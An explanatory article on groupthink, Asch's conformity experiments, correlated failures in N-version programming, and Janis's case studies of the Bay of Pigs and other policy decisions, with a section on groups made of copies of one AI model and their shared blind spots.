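# Groupthink, cognitive diversity and error correction in homogeneous decision-making groups

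## Two ways a group of similar members misses its mistakes

A group corrects errors when it finds and fixes mistakes that a member working alone would have missed. Boards, juries, cabinets and review panels exist partly to do this. Psychologists, economists and engineers have studied why they sometimes fail, often focusing on groups whose members have similar training, outlooks or loyalties. The best-known account is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's theory that cohesive groups under certain conditions seek agreement at the expense of critical appraisal. The theory does not explain every bad group decision, because a group can go wrong without any pressure to agree. The same questions now arise about groups whose members are copies of one AI model.

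Suppose a hospital committee of eight unanimously approves a plan to put backup generators in a basement that floods. The minutes would not show why nobody raised the flood risk. Perhaps one member had seen the flood map but kept quiet after hearing seven colleagues praise the plan. Or perhaps all eight were electrical engineers who checked the load, the fuel supply and the switching, as they had been trained to do, and none of them thought about flooding.

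The member who kept quiet is an example of social conformity, in which members have a correct doubt, or could form one, but drop or hide it because others agree. The eight engineers have a shared blind spot, an error that all members make independently because they have the same knowledge, training or method. A hydrologist on the committee might have caught the error, and would have added cognitive diversity, meaning differences in knowledge, ways of representing a problem, or methods of solving it. This is distinct from demographic diversity, meaning differences in characteristics such as age, sex, nationality and ethnicity, because eight electrical engineers from eight countries could still all overlook the water.

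Goal coherence is the degree to which the members of an organization want the same outcomes. It does not measure whether they believe the same things. The hospital committee's goal coherence is about as high as it could be, because everyone on it wants the lights to stay on in a storm, but the committee still puts the generators in the basement.

### Conformity: Asch's lines

To isolate conformity, an experimenter needs a question that almost everyone answers correctly when alone. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male college students who sat in a classroom and said aloud, in seating order, which of three lines matched a standard line. Asch had coached all but one of them. The remaining student sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others before he answered.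 On 12 of the 18 trials, the coached students all named the same wrong line, which differed from the standard by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

People who matched the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority went along with it in an average of 36.8 per cent of their judgements, though about a quarter of them never yielded and some yielded nearly every time.

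Asch then varied the size of the opposition. Subjects erred on 3.6 per cent of trials against a single opponent, 13.6 per cent against two, and 31.8 per cent against three. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, did not increase errors further. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, subjects made only a fourth as many errors. Even when the lone dissenter always picked a line that was further off than the majority's choice, errors fell to 9 per cent. This fits the idea that being the only one to disagree was itself the burden. It is hard to explain if subjects were simply counting votes as evidence about the lines, since the dissenter's answer was plainly worse than the majority's. When a truthful partner joined the majority after six trials, though, errors rose almost to the level that a unanimous majority produced.

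In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the full monograph on the experiments, Asch (1956) reported from interviews that some of the students who yielded still saw the lines correctly but went along because they found open opposition unendurable. Others stopped treating their own eyesight as evidence and tried to see what the majority seemed to see. Both count as social conformity in the sense used here, because a correct judgement was available and the agreement of others displaced it. But a member who has hidden a doubt can still voice it when asked, while one who has talked himself out of it may not be able to.

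The basic effect has held up. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus, 202 of whom provided valid cases. Each subject sat with five confederates who gave wrong answers on six of ten line tasks, and subjects erred on 33 per cent of those six. A randomly chosen half earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate fell to 25 per cent, so a modest reward reduced conformity but did not eliminate it. The same groups also answered five political questions. Subjects agreed with giving trade unions more power 72 per cent of the time when the confederates favoured it and 29 per cent when they opposed it. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

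The one-third figure should not be applied to real committees. Franzen and Mader studied students among strangers, playing for small sums, and cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent, well below Asch's. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) report in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* that results have also been mixed when the task was more ambiguous than comparing lines, and most committee business is more ambiguous than that. In a 2019 replication from Bosnia and Herzegovina, summarized in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, subjects conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Similarity may therefore add to the pressure to agree, apart from any knowledge the members share.

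### Shared blind spots: Knight and Leveson's programs

Isolating a shared blind spot requires people to work on the same problem without hearing one another's answers. Software engineers created this arrangement for practical reasons in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system acts on the majority's output. The method's expected high reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on about one input in a million.

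In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated trial cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared every output with that of a reference program that had already come through several million tests.

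Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that expected number as about 127, given the same individual failure rates. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Failures also overlapped between sites. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of those too.

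The shared faults in this experiment came from the problem itself and from how people tend to approach it, not from deference to a majority, since the programmers had no majority to hear. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by treating one point as the corner of an angle and checking whether the angle is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer remembered only one of the two possibilities. Four others assumed that comparing the cosines of angles is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which holds in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Experience did not reliably prevent them, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the common faults. Knight and Leveson also found that their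 students varied considerably in education and experience, which suggests that varied backgrounds don't guarantee cognitive diversity.

Proponents of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done. Knight and Leveson had limited their original conclusions to the one application they used, and they wrote that N-version systems might still work, only less well than the independence assumption predicts. They thought it unlikely that the single specification had misled all the programmers, as is often suspected, because an earlier experiment had exposed the document's ambiguities and they had rewritten it in response.

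A recent repetition is more compatible with that suspicion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents that ran on 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification called for. Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification's text about angles.

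They also measured how much voting could help. Across all possible trios of programs, a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no trio failed more than 419 times. But the 95th percentile barely changed, falling from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for trios, because voting removed errors that only one program in a trio made but not those that two shared.

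### Telling the two failures apart

Both experiments had a correct answer from outside the group, which the hospital committee lacks. Asch could measure his lines, and Knight and Leveson had their reference program. A committee usually has to diagnose itself from the inside, and what it would find and could do depends on which of the two failures it has.

| | Social conformity | Shared blind spot |
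|---|---|---|
| What members think privately | At least one has a correct doubt, or had one before hearing the others | Nobody has the doubt; agreement is sincere |
| What a secret first vote would show | Some votes against the plan | A unanimous or nearly unanimous vote for it |
| Whether more members of the same kind help | Only if one of them speaks up; otherwise they enlarge the majority | Not with the error they share, though they can outvote one member's private slip |
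| Which remedies can work | Written or secret answers before discussion; a visible ally for the doubter | Members with different knowledge or methods; new information; a test against the world |

The vote has to come before anyone has spoken. Asch (1956) ran a variation in which 14 subjects heard the majority's answers but wrote down their own. Their error rate fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the public rate, which suggests that much of the public yielding did not reflect what subjects believed. The rate was still higher than for people judging alone. All but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their papers with the majority's answers, so their privacy was incomplete, and some may by then have doubted what they saw. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* raises another problem with the comparison, that answering privately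 while everyone else answers aloud is odd and may itself affect the answers. Asking people afterwards whether they held back cannot replace an early vote, because all of Asch's yielding subjects underestimated how often they had conformed.

A secret first vote can expose hidden doubts, but it cannot show whether the members share a blind spot. Eight electrical engineers could all vote in secret for the basement whether the plan was good or bad. Agreement can occur when the group is right, when every member has missed the same thing, or, if the vote was public, when most members privately object. Telling a good plan from a bad one requires a further check that draws on knowledge the engineers did not bring, such as the flood map or a hydrologist's opinion.

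The two failures can also reinforce each other. Suppose that seven of the eight members miss the flood risk because of their common training, while the eighth grew up by the river and remembers the streets flooding. She is in the position of Asch's subject, except that her seven opponents are sincere. The blind spot has created a unanimous majority, and conformity may silence the one person who could correct it. Fixing only one of the failures would not be enough here. If the committee votes in secret, she can vote against the plan, but under majority rule it still passes seven to one unless someone asks the reason for the dissenting vote. If the hospital instead adds a hydrologist but doesn't change how meetings run, the hydrologist may keep quiet too, although the two of them would be allies, which Asch's results suggest could matter a good deal.

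### Why copies of one AI model reopen the question

Here, a copy is one running instance of an AI model. Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to any input. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of the AI company Anthropic said that every server running a given version of its model Claude loads the same unchanging file (quoted in Willison, 2024). Copies do not automatically share experience. Instances have separate contexts and no common memory, according to Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), and many of them handle a small subtask without information about its purpose.

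Developers can already assemble such copies into something like an organization. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's public account of how it wants Claude to behave, provides for one instance of Claude directing others as subagents. It also allows businesses that use Claude to give it their own instructions, persona or information. Copies can therefore differ in what they know about a case and in the role they play. Common training could give them the same broad aims, and so more agreement about goals than human organizations usually reach. But a user's instructions can still set copies at odds. For example, the constitution foresees Claude negotiating for one person against another instance that represents someone else.

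Human groups are never as uniform as copies of a single model. Knight and Leveson's students had read different books, taken different courses and held different jobs, yet their programs still failed together ten times as often as chance would predict. Ron and colleagues used different models from several companies and drew only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so their figures do not show how much the failures of repeated runs of a single model would overlap. Copies share all the training that produces their blind spots, so only differences in instructions, information or chance can lead one copy to notice what another has missed. A copy that did notice might still conform when the other copies disagreed with it. Experiments on people cannot settle whether it would, because Asch's students feared standing alone, and a machine may have no such fear or may have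 acquired one from training on human writing.

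## Janis's case studies of policy failures, 1971 to 1982

Irving Janis started from the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles that President John F. Kennedy approved in April 1961. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, he wondered how such intelligent men could have accepted the CIA's "stupid, patchwork plan." While teaching a Yale seminar on small groups, he suggested that Kennedy's advisers had behaved like the ordinary citizens he studied, who sought agreement when they felt strong solidarity. He published the idea in a magazine article in 1971, expanded it into the book *Victims of Groupthink* in 1972, and revised the book in 1982.

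### The causal chain

In his 1971 article *Groupthink*, Janis distinguished groupthink from conformity out of fear of punishment. Members of a close-knit group feel accepted, so they have less reason to censor themselves out of fear, which by itself should make them argue more freely. But they also adopt the group's norms as their own and feel an inner compulsion to avoid disunity, which inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. The nearest parallel among Asch's subjects is the student who talked himself out of what he saw, rather than the one who saw the right line and kept quiet.

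The full theory is a causal chain. Certain conditions make members seek agreement, the search for agreement produces eight visible symptoms, and a group with those symptoms makes decisions in seven defective ways, which lowers its chance of success. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, sets out the 1982 version, which has three groups of starting conditions:

- Cohesion: the members value one another and their place in the group.
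- Structural faults: the group is insulated from outside opinion, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no settled method for weighing options, and its members are alike in background and ideology.
- Stressful circumstances: the group faces an outside threat, or its members' self-esteem is temporarily low because of a recent failure, a task that seems too hard, or a moral dilemma.

Aldag (2022) explains in *Groupthink* that cohesion is necessary but not sufficient for groupthink, so a close group with good procedures and an open-minded leader may avoid it.

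According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), Janis named only four conditions for groupthink in 1972: cohesion, insulation, the lack of an impartial leader and the lack of methodical procedures. The 1982 edition added similarity of members' ideology, high stress from external threats, and low self-esteem. Janis had mentioned shared values and stress in passing in 1971, but had not made them formal parts of the model. He treated similarity as one more reason for members to seek agreement. He did not treat it as a source of errors that like-minded people would make even if they never met, which is the problem Knight and Leveson found among their programmers.

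The eight symptoms fall into three types. In the first, the group overestimates itself:

- Members share an illusion of invulnerability, which makes them too optimistic and too willing to take risks.
- They take the group's morality for granted and ignore the ethical consequences of what they decide.

In the second, the group closes its mind:

- Members rationalize together, explaining away warnings and setbacks.
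- They hold stereotyped views of opponents as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to resist.

In the third, members press one another towards uniformity:

- They censor themselves when they have doubts.
- They believe that everyone agrees, partly because they take silence for consent.
- They put direct pressure on anyone who questions the group's view.
- Some appoint themselves "mindguards", Janis's word for members who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest.

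A group in this state considers too few alternatives and too few of its own objectives. It does not examine the risks of the option it prefers or reconsider those it rejected. It seeks little expert information, pays attention mainly to facts that support its choice, and makes no plan in case things go wrong.

### The Bay of Pigs

The CIA's plan had changed repeatedly by the time Kennedy's advisers judged it. Bates and Rosenbloom (1998) recount in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* that the agency first planned, in January 1960, to send fewer than thirty exiles to join the underground opposition to Fidel Castro. By November it had lost faith in the underground, and Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, had turned the project into a seaborne invasion. The version Kennedy inherited would have landed the exiles near Trinidad, a Cuban city close to mountains where guerrillas were already active.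 Kennedy thought this looked too much like an American invasion, and on 11 March 1961 he asked for something less conspicuous. Four days later the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles to the west.

The plan depended on the assumptions that the United States could hide its part in the invasion, that a few old bombers would destroy Castro's air force on the ground, that many Cubans would then rise in support, and that, if they did not, the exiles could escape to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas.

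Officials had reason to doubt all of this. The *New York Times* had described the exiles' training camp in January, and three officers who inspected it put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15. A planning paper of 16 March, now in the National Archives, estimated that 25 per cent of Cubans would actively support a successful landing, although CIA analysts had earlier reported that Castro had massive popular support. The mountains were eighty miles from the new landing site, across swamps.

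Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed out this last problem to Kennedy, but the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a digest of the official documents, shows that Bissell did. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether a defeated force could melt into the countryside, and Bissell answered that the whole force would have to be withdrawn. Yet by 8 April Kennedy was again saying that the men could "melt into the mountains", and Bissell himself told Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, that they could become guerrillas. An inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor later found that this belief had greatly influenced the President and his senior officials. Self-censorship does not explain the mistake, because Kennedy had asked about the problem and been answered correctly.

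The group never properly considered other doubts. In February Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and special assistant at the White House, warned Kennedy that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised the operation. His *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* predicted protest and sabotage across Latin America. Chester Bowles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, learned of the plan in late March and wrote to his superior, Dean Rusk, to oppose it. In *A U.S. Diplomat Expresses Misgivings About the Bay of Pigs Invasion*, he urged the government not to go ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". Rusk did not pass the objection on to the group.

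Senator William Fulbright, who had learned of the plan from newspapers, gave Kennedy a memo calling it illegal, immoral and likely to fail. On 4 April Kennedy let him make his case to the advisers. When Fulbright finished, Kennedy began asking the advisers for a yes or no on the invasion without opening a discussion of Fulbright's points. Nobody voted no, though several later said they had had serious doubts. Kennedy did not call on Schlesinger during the meeting but asked his opinion privately afterwards. Schlesinger gave a hurried answer and wrote a fuller memo the next morning, which Kennedy read but never discussed in detail. A week later Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the President had made up his mind, and told him not to push the matter further.

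The landing began on 17 April and collapsed within three days. The first air strike had put only five of Cuba's 29 planes definitely out of action. On Rusk's advice, Kennedy then called off the second strike because he feared it would expose the American role. The surviving planes sank ships carrying most of the brigade's ammunition, and the expected uprising did not happen.

Janis matched these events to his symptoms of groupthink. He saw an illusion of invulnerability in the advisers' continued faith in the plan's secrecy after news of it had leaked, and stereotyping in their low opinion of Castro and his forces. He inferred that the advisers took the group's morality for granted because they did not discuss the moral objections of Schlesinger and Fulbright. He saw pressure on dissenters in the way Kennedy ran the meetings. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he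 let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once, and he passed over Schlesinger in the crucial vote.

Schlesinger was also Janis's main example of self-censorship. He wrote afterwards that his impulse to protest had been "simply undone by the circumstances of the discussion". He also recalled an atmosphere of assumed consensus, which Janis called an illusion of unanimity because Kennedy, Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara held widely differing assumptions about the plan. Janis identified Robert Kennedy and Rusk as the mindguards. The 1971 article illustrates the remaining symptom, collective rationalization, with examples from Vietnam and Pearl Harbor but none from the Bay of Pigs.

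This is good evidence that people with correct doubts kept quiet, but weaker evidence that cohesion was the reason. The administration was less than three months old, and Bates and Rosenbloom describe men worried about rank and reputation. Schlesinger, a professor new to government, thought that persisting would only earn him a "name as a nuisance". Rusk may have feared looking soft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, thought it impertinent to volunteer opinions on another agency's operation. They told Kennedy that the original plan had a "fair chance", which the general who led their review had expected readers to take as "not too good". Janis had contrasted groupthink with such calculations about the risks of speaking up. A 1989 re-analysis by Clark McCauley, which Esser summarizes, likewise found that some members had agreed in public without being convinced.

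Practical pressures also pushed towards approval. Guatemala's president wanted the exiles out of his country by the end of April, the rainy season was about to halt their training, and Castro would soon receive Soviet jets. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, warned of a "disposal problem" if the government brought the men to the United States, where they would talk. A committee of strangers would have faced the same deadlines. More candour could not have fixed every error either, because none of the advisers was suppressing a doubt about the CIA's reading of aerial photographs of the bay. Its analysts had mistaken coral reefs for seaweed and cloud reflections, and several landing boats sank on the reefs.

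### Pearl Harbor, Korea, Vietnam and Watergate

In 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel and his staff in Hawaii concentrated on training despite warnings that Japan might attack. When his intelligence chief reported that he had lost radio contact with the Japanese aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu. Janis treated the shared laughter at this joke as a typical sign of groupthink. But the officers also believed that Japan would never dare start a war it was sure to lose. If each of them had brought that belief from his own naval training, a shared blind spot at least partly explains their error.

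In the Korean case, President Harry Truman and his advisers decided in 1950 to send troops across the 38th parallel into North Korea. The decision widened a war that had begun as a defence of the South, and Chinese forces soon entered it.

Janis's account of Vietnam covers 1964 to 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers kept escalating the war despite repeated setbacks. Before the bombing of North Vietnam began, some of them predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring its leaders to negotiate. When asked what would happen if the strikes failed, they said that another four weeks would be enough. The group also tamed its dissenters by tolerating them within limits. Members could object as long as they kept their doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the group's basic assumptions. This mechanism differs from silence because the group knew what the dissenters thought.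 Everyone in the room knew the views of Johnson's aide Bill Moyers, for example, and Johnson greeted him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

Janis added Watergate in 1982. President Richard Nixon and his aides had covered up the White House's involvement in a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters, and Janis considered this his best example of groupthink. He found all seven decision defects and seven of the eight symptoms, all except the belief in the group's morality. The psychologist Bertram Raven had argued in 1974 that Nixon's men were not a close group and that only loyalty to Nixon and the wish to belong bound them together. Janis replied that Raven had counted twelve people when only five were the real decision-makers, and that those five got along well at the time that mattered. Esser reports this exchange in detail, and it shows how much a judgment about the group's cohesion could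 depend on whom the analyst counted as a member.

### The Marshall Plan and the missile crisis

For contrast, Janis studied two decisions that he judged successful. In 1947 a State Department planning staff under George Kennan helped work out the Marshall Plan, the American programme to prevent economic collapse in post-war Europe. In October 1962 Kennedy and his advisers chose a naval blockade in response to Soviet missiles in Cuba. The second case matters more to the theory because, as Janis pointed out, the group had essentially the same members as in 1961. If the same men reasoned badly in 1961 and well in 1962, their intelligence cannot explain the difference. Janis credited the changes Kennedy had made to the way they worked.

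Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* describes several of these changes. The advisers talked without regard to rank. They split into subgroups, which wrote rival recommendations and then criticized each other's papers. The President stayed away from some meetings so that his presence would not inhibit the others. In his 1972 book, Janis also stressed that the President expected members to question every part of a proposal, including parts outside their own departments' business, and that he relied on his brother and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen to press objections.

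The sources for this story are biased. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of Robert Kennedy's role to *Thirteen Days*, which Sorensen helped put together. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* goes further and accuses the Kennedy circle's memoirists, who took part in the procedures Janis was praising, of "often false history" that sometimes involved knowing deception.

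By 1962 the advisers had new procedures, but they had also lived through a humiliating failure and had reason to distrust confident briefings. Documents posted by the National Security Archive (2026) show that Kennedy considered reorganizing the CIA, and even dismantling it, after the Bay of Pigs. He might have questioned the next plan harder under any procedure, so Janis overstated the effect of the new methods when he wrote that they had ensured the group would not repeat its mistakes.

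### Recommendations to leaders

Janis drew nine recommendations from the practices of the two successful groups:

1. Ask every member to act as a critical evaluator, and accept criticism of your own views.
2. Do not state a preference at the start.
3. Set up several outside groups, under different leaders, to work on the same question.
4. Have members discuss the matter with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report the reactions.
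5. Invite outside experts to meetings and encourage them to challenge the core members.
6. Give at least one member the role of devil's advocate whenever the group evaluates alternatives.
7. When a rival is involved, spend a long session on its warning signals and on different accounts of what it may intend.
8. Divide the group into subgroups from time to time, then bring them together to settle their differences.
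9. After a preliminary agreement, hold a "second-chance" meeting at which everyone states any remaining doubts.

Most of these measures bring out doubts that somebody already has. A second-chance meeting could have helped Schlesinger voice his doubts, but the group would still not have known about the coral reefs. Outside experts and colleagues from other departments can also supply knowledge that the whole group lacks. Parallel groups do so only if their members think differently from those in the first group.

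Janis called his recommendations hypothetical and listed their drawbacks. Open criticism can prolong debate when a crisis needs a quick answer, and it can leave members angry or dejected. Involving outside groups increases the risk of leaks. He had no experimental evidence on the remedies. A separate line of research later developed on whether an appointed devil's advocate does as much good as a sincere dissenter.

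### Cases with known endings

Janis built his theory by comparing four fiascos with two successes. He chose the cases knowing how each had ended, then looked in the records for what set the two groups apart. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it cannot show how often groups with the same symptoms decide well, or how often groups without them fail. Six cases are also few for a theory with this many parts. In a 1980 passage quoted by McGraw Hill, Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt complained that half the symptoms had no connection with the search for agreement, and called the theory a "grab-bag of phenomena" from a sample of six.

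He also judged whether each symptom was present when he already knew the outcome and what his theory required. If the invasion had succeeded, the same decision might have looked resolute, and Fulbright's speech might have served as proof that Kennedy welcomed dissent. Some symptoms, such as a group's belief in its own morality, are especially open to this problem. Janis said the evidence for that belief usually lies in what members leave unsaid, and many things go unsaid in any meeting. He conceded that the evidence was scant for Johnson's Tuesday lunches, where advisers weighed civilian casualties against military advantage when choosing bombing targets, and he offered a suspicion. Kirkus Reviews warned of tautology in its review of the 1972 book and noted that Janis admitted the documents were patchy.

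Watergate was meant to be more of a test of the theory than the earlier cases, and Janis examined it more systematically, checking for antecedents and decision defects as well as symptoms. But he also used it to add ideological similarity and external stress to the theory, so it cannot independently confirm those additions.

Janis set a demanding standard for applying the label "groupthink". In a 1989 book that Aldag quotes, he wrote that an analyst had to see whether "practically all the symptoms were manifested", not just a few of the eight, and whether the antecedent conditions and the defects of decision-making were also present. By that rule, neither one intimidated doubter nor a disastrous unanimous vote is enough to establish groupthink. Watergate qualifies with seven of the eight symptoms, though Janis set no minimum number.

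The theory is less specific about how many of the antecedent conditions a group must have. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) distinguishes three readings. On the strict reading, groupthink should occur only when all the conditions are present. On the additive reading, it should grow stronger as more of them appear. On the third, the outcome depends on the particular combination of conditions. If an experimenter gives a group a domineering leader and finds no groupthink, the result is evidence against the theory on some of these readings but not others.

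## What tests of groupthink found, 1977 to 2022

Janis built his theory on cases whose outcomes he already knew, so it needed testing on other evidence. But Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years, although many textbooks already presented groupthink as fact. Some researchers coded the records of real decisions, while others varied one or two of Janis's conditions in groups of students and measured how the groups worked.

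### Coding the historical record

In an early archival test, published in 1979, the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed public statements by the leaders behind three decisions that Janis blamed on groupthink (Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and two that he admired (the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis). If Janis was right, leaders in the groupthink cases should have discussed issues more simplistically, praised their own side more and disparaged their opponents more. Esser reports that the first two predictions held, but that these leaders were no harsher about their opponents. Tetlock suggested that public statements might not reveal what leaders thought of an enemy. The same doubt applies to the results that favoured Janis, because a president who has just sent troops abroad has reason to speak simply and praise the nation, however carefully his advisers argued in private.

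In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues tried to study the meetings more directly. They took Janis's seven main cases and added three that he had named as likely candidates: the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany, the American rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the attempted rescue of American hostages in Iran. For each case they used a Q-sort to record how particular books or articles portrayed the group. In a Q-sort, a rater arranges a fixed set of statements from least to most characteristic. They then compared the results with ideal profiles of groupthink, of other kinds of poor decision-making and of vigilant decision-making.

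The comparison confirmed Janis's classification of all seven cases. The appeasement cabinet also matched the groupthink profile, but the groups behind the two rescues did not. A less systematic study from 1984 had found all eight symptoms in the decision to attempt one of those rescues, in Iran, so the result for a case could depend on the method.

Tetlock and his colleagues also tested the causal chain with LISREL, a statistical technique that checks how well a proposed sequence of causes fits the correlations in the data. They found strong links from structural and procedural faults to the search for agreement, from that search to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to defective decisions. The links from cohesion and from stressful circumstances were weak, and the team suggested a simpler model without either. According to Rose, the team defined cohesion as having clear, shared goals, which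 is close to goal coherence. Their result therefore counts against the idea that wanting the same outcome is enough to make a group stop criticizing its plans. But ten cases are few for a statistical model, and the writers whose accounts the team coded knew how each case had ended.

### Silent doubt or sincere belief

In *Group think*, Janis described a "non-deliberate suppression of critical thought", in which members take on the group's view as their own. Clark McCauley checked this against Janis's case histories in 1989. He distinguished compliance, in which a member agrees in public but not in private, from internalization, in which the member comes to believe the group's view. He also split the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first agreed quickly that the Soviet missiles called for a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink. They then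 considered carefully what form the response should take.

McCauley found compliance in only two of his six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. In the other four (Pearl Harbor, Korea, Watergate and the first missile crisis decision), the members apparently believed what they said. A secret ballot might therefore have exposed doubters before the Bay of Pigs landing. In Korea, it would probably have produced a sincere majority for crossing the 38th parallel, and Janis's second-chance meeting would have drawn out few doubts.

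Members who sincerely believed in a decision may have conformed, adopting the view because their colleagues held it, or they may have shared a blind spot and arrived with the view already, as Admiral Kimmel's officers may have done before Pearl Harbor. McCauley could not reliably tell these apart, because case histories seldom record what people thought before the first meeting. He found that similarity among members was one of the best predictors of groupthink, along with insulation and a leader who promotes a solution. He also thought that compliance might be more likely where members were less alike. That would make sense if similar people tend to agree without being pressured and dissimilar people do not, but two cases of compliance are too few to establish it.

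Even the best predictors were not very strong. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, tallied McCauley's codings and noted that all eight decisions came from cohesive groups under external threat, so neither cohesion nor threat could distinguish the good decisions from the bad. Across the other six conditions, the six groupthink cases had 21 of a possible 36 (58 per cent), and the two successes had five of 12 (42 per cent). Without Watergate, which had all six conditions, the groupthink figure falls to 50 per cent.

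### Cohesion in the laboratory

Unlike historians, experimenters could compare close-knit groups with groups of strangers. In 1977 Matie Flowers asked 40 teams of four students, some made up of acquaintances and others of strangers, to resolve a crisis at a school. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could measure how much information members shared. Acquaintance made no difference to the number of facts the teams used or solutions they proposed, and she suggested dropping cohesion as a critical variable in the theory.

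Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment contradicted Janis more directly. She compared groups of strangers with groups of students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks, and gave each group 20 minutes to decide whom a company should lay off. The strangers kept more information to themselves than the classmates did. Janis had expected members' desire for unity to outweigh the freedom that comes with feeling accepted, but it did not in Leana's groups.

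Brian Mullen and three colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their data hinted at a harmful effect in larger groups whose members were united by liking one another rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group. An experiment by Bernthal and Insko with 46 groups, which Rose summarizes, also linked groupthink to social and emotional closeness but not to commitment to the task.

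In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had not created the conditions Janis described. Students who are told they should get on well do not necessarily see themselves as a group, and a fictional crisis has few personal consequences for them. So they gave some of their 60 three-person groups a group name to wear and five minutes to list what the members had in common, while other groups listed their differences. They also pointed a video camera at some groups and warned them that recordings of dysfunctional groups would be used in training courses on campus and at companies.

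Each group then had to improve a production line on which work kept piling up in front of an ageing worker called Joe. Raters scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers when none were available earned a 1, and rotating everyone through the positions each hour earned a 7. The average scores were:

| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

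Cohesive groups under threat produced poor solutions, as Janis predicted, which no earlier experiment had shown. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly. Threat alone clearly improved the solutions, and cohesion alone may have done so, although its score of 3.40 did not differ reliably from the two low scores. The symptoms of groupthink were not concentrated in the groups with both conditions, and members of cohesive groups again reported less self-censorship. Something lowered the quality of decisions in the groups with both conditions, but the results do not show that it worked through the causal chain Janis proposed.

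In a later experiment, Turner and colleagues gave some threatened groups a distraction that could excuse a poor performance. These groups made better decisions than threatened groups without an excuse. The researchers concluded that groupthink is a collective effort to protect the group's image. On this account, members avoid criticism because it threatens their view of the group, whether or not they like one another.

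### Directive leaders and methodical procedures

Janis's claim about leaders received the most consistent support. Flowers trained some leaders to invite ideas and others to press for their own solution. Teams with leaders who invited ideas proposed more solutions and used more facts. In Leana's experiment, groups whose leaders stated a preference early tended to accept it, but their members agreed with it less in private. McCauley found the same compliance at the Bay of Pigs. Fodor and Smith chose leaders by how strongly they wanted power, and found in 1982 that groups under power-seeking leaders mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer options.

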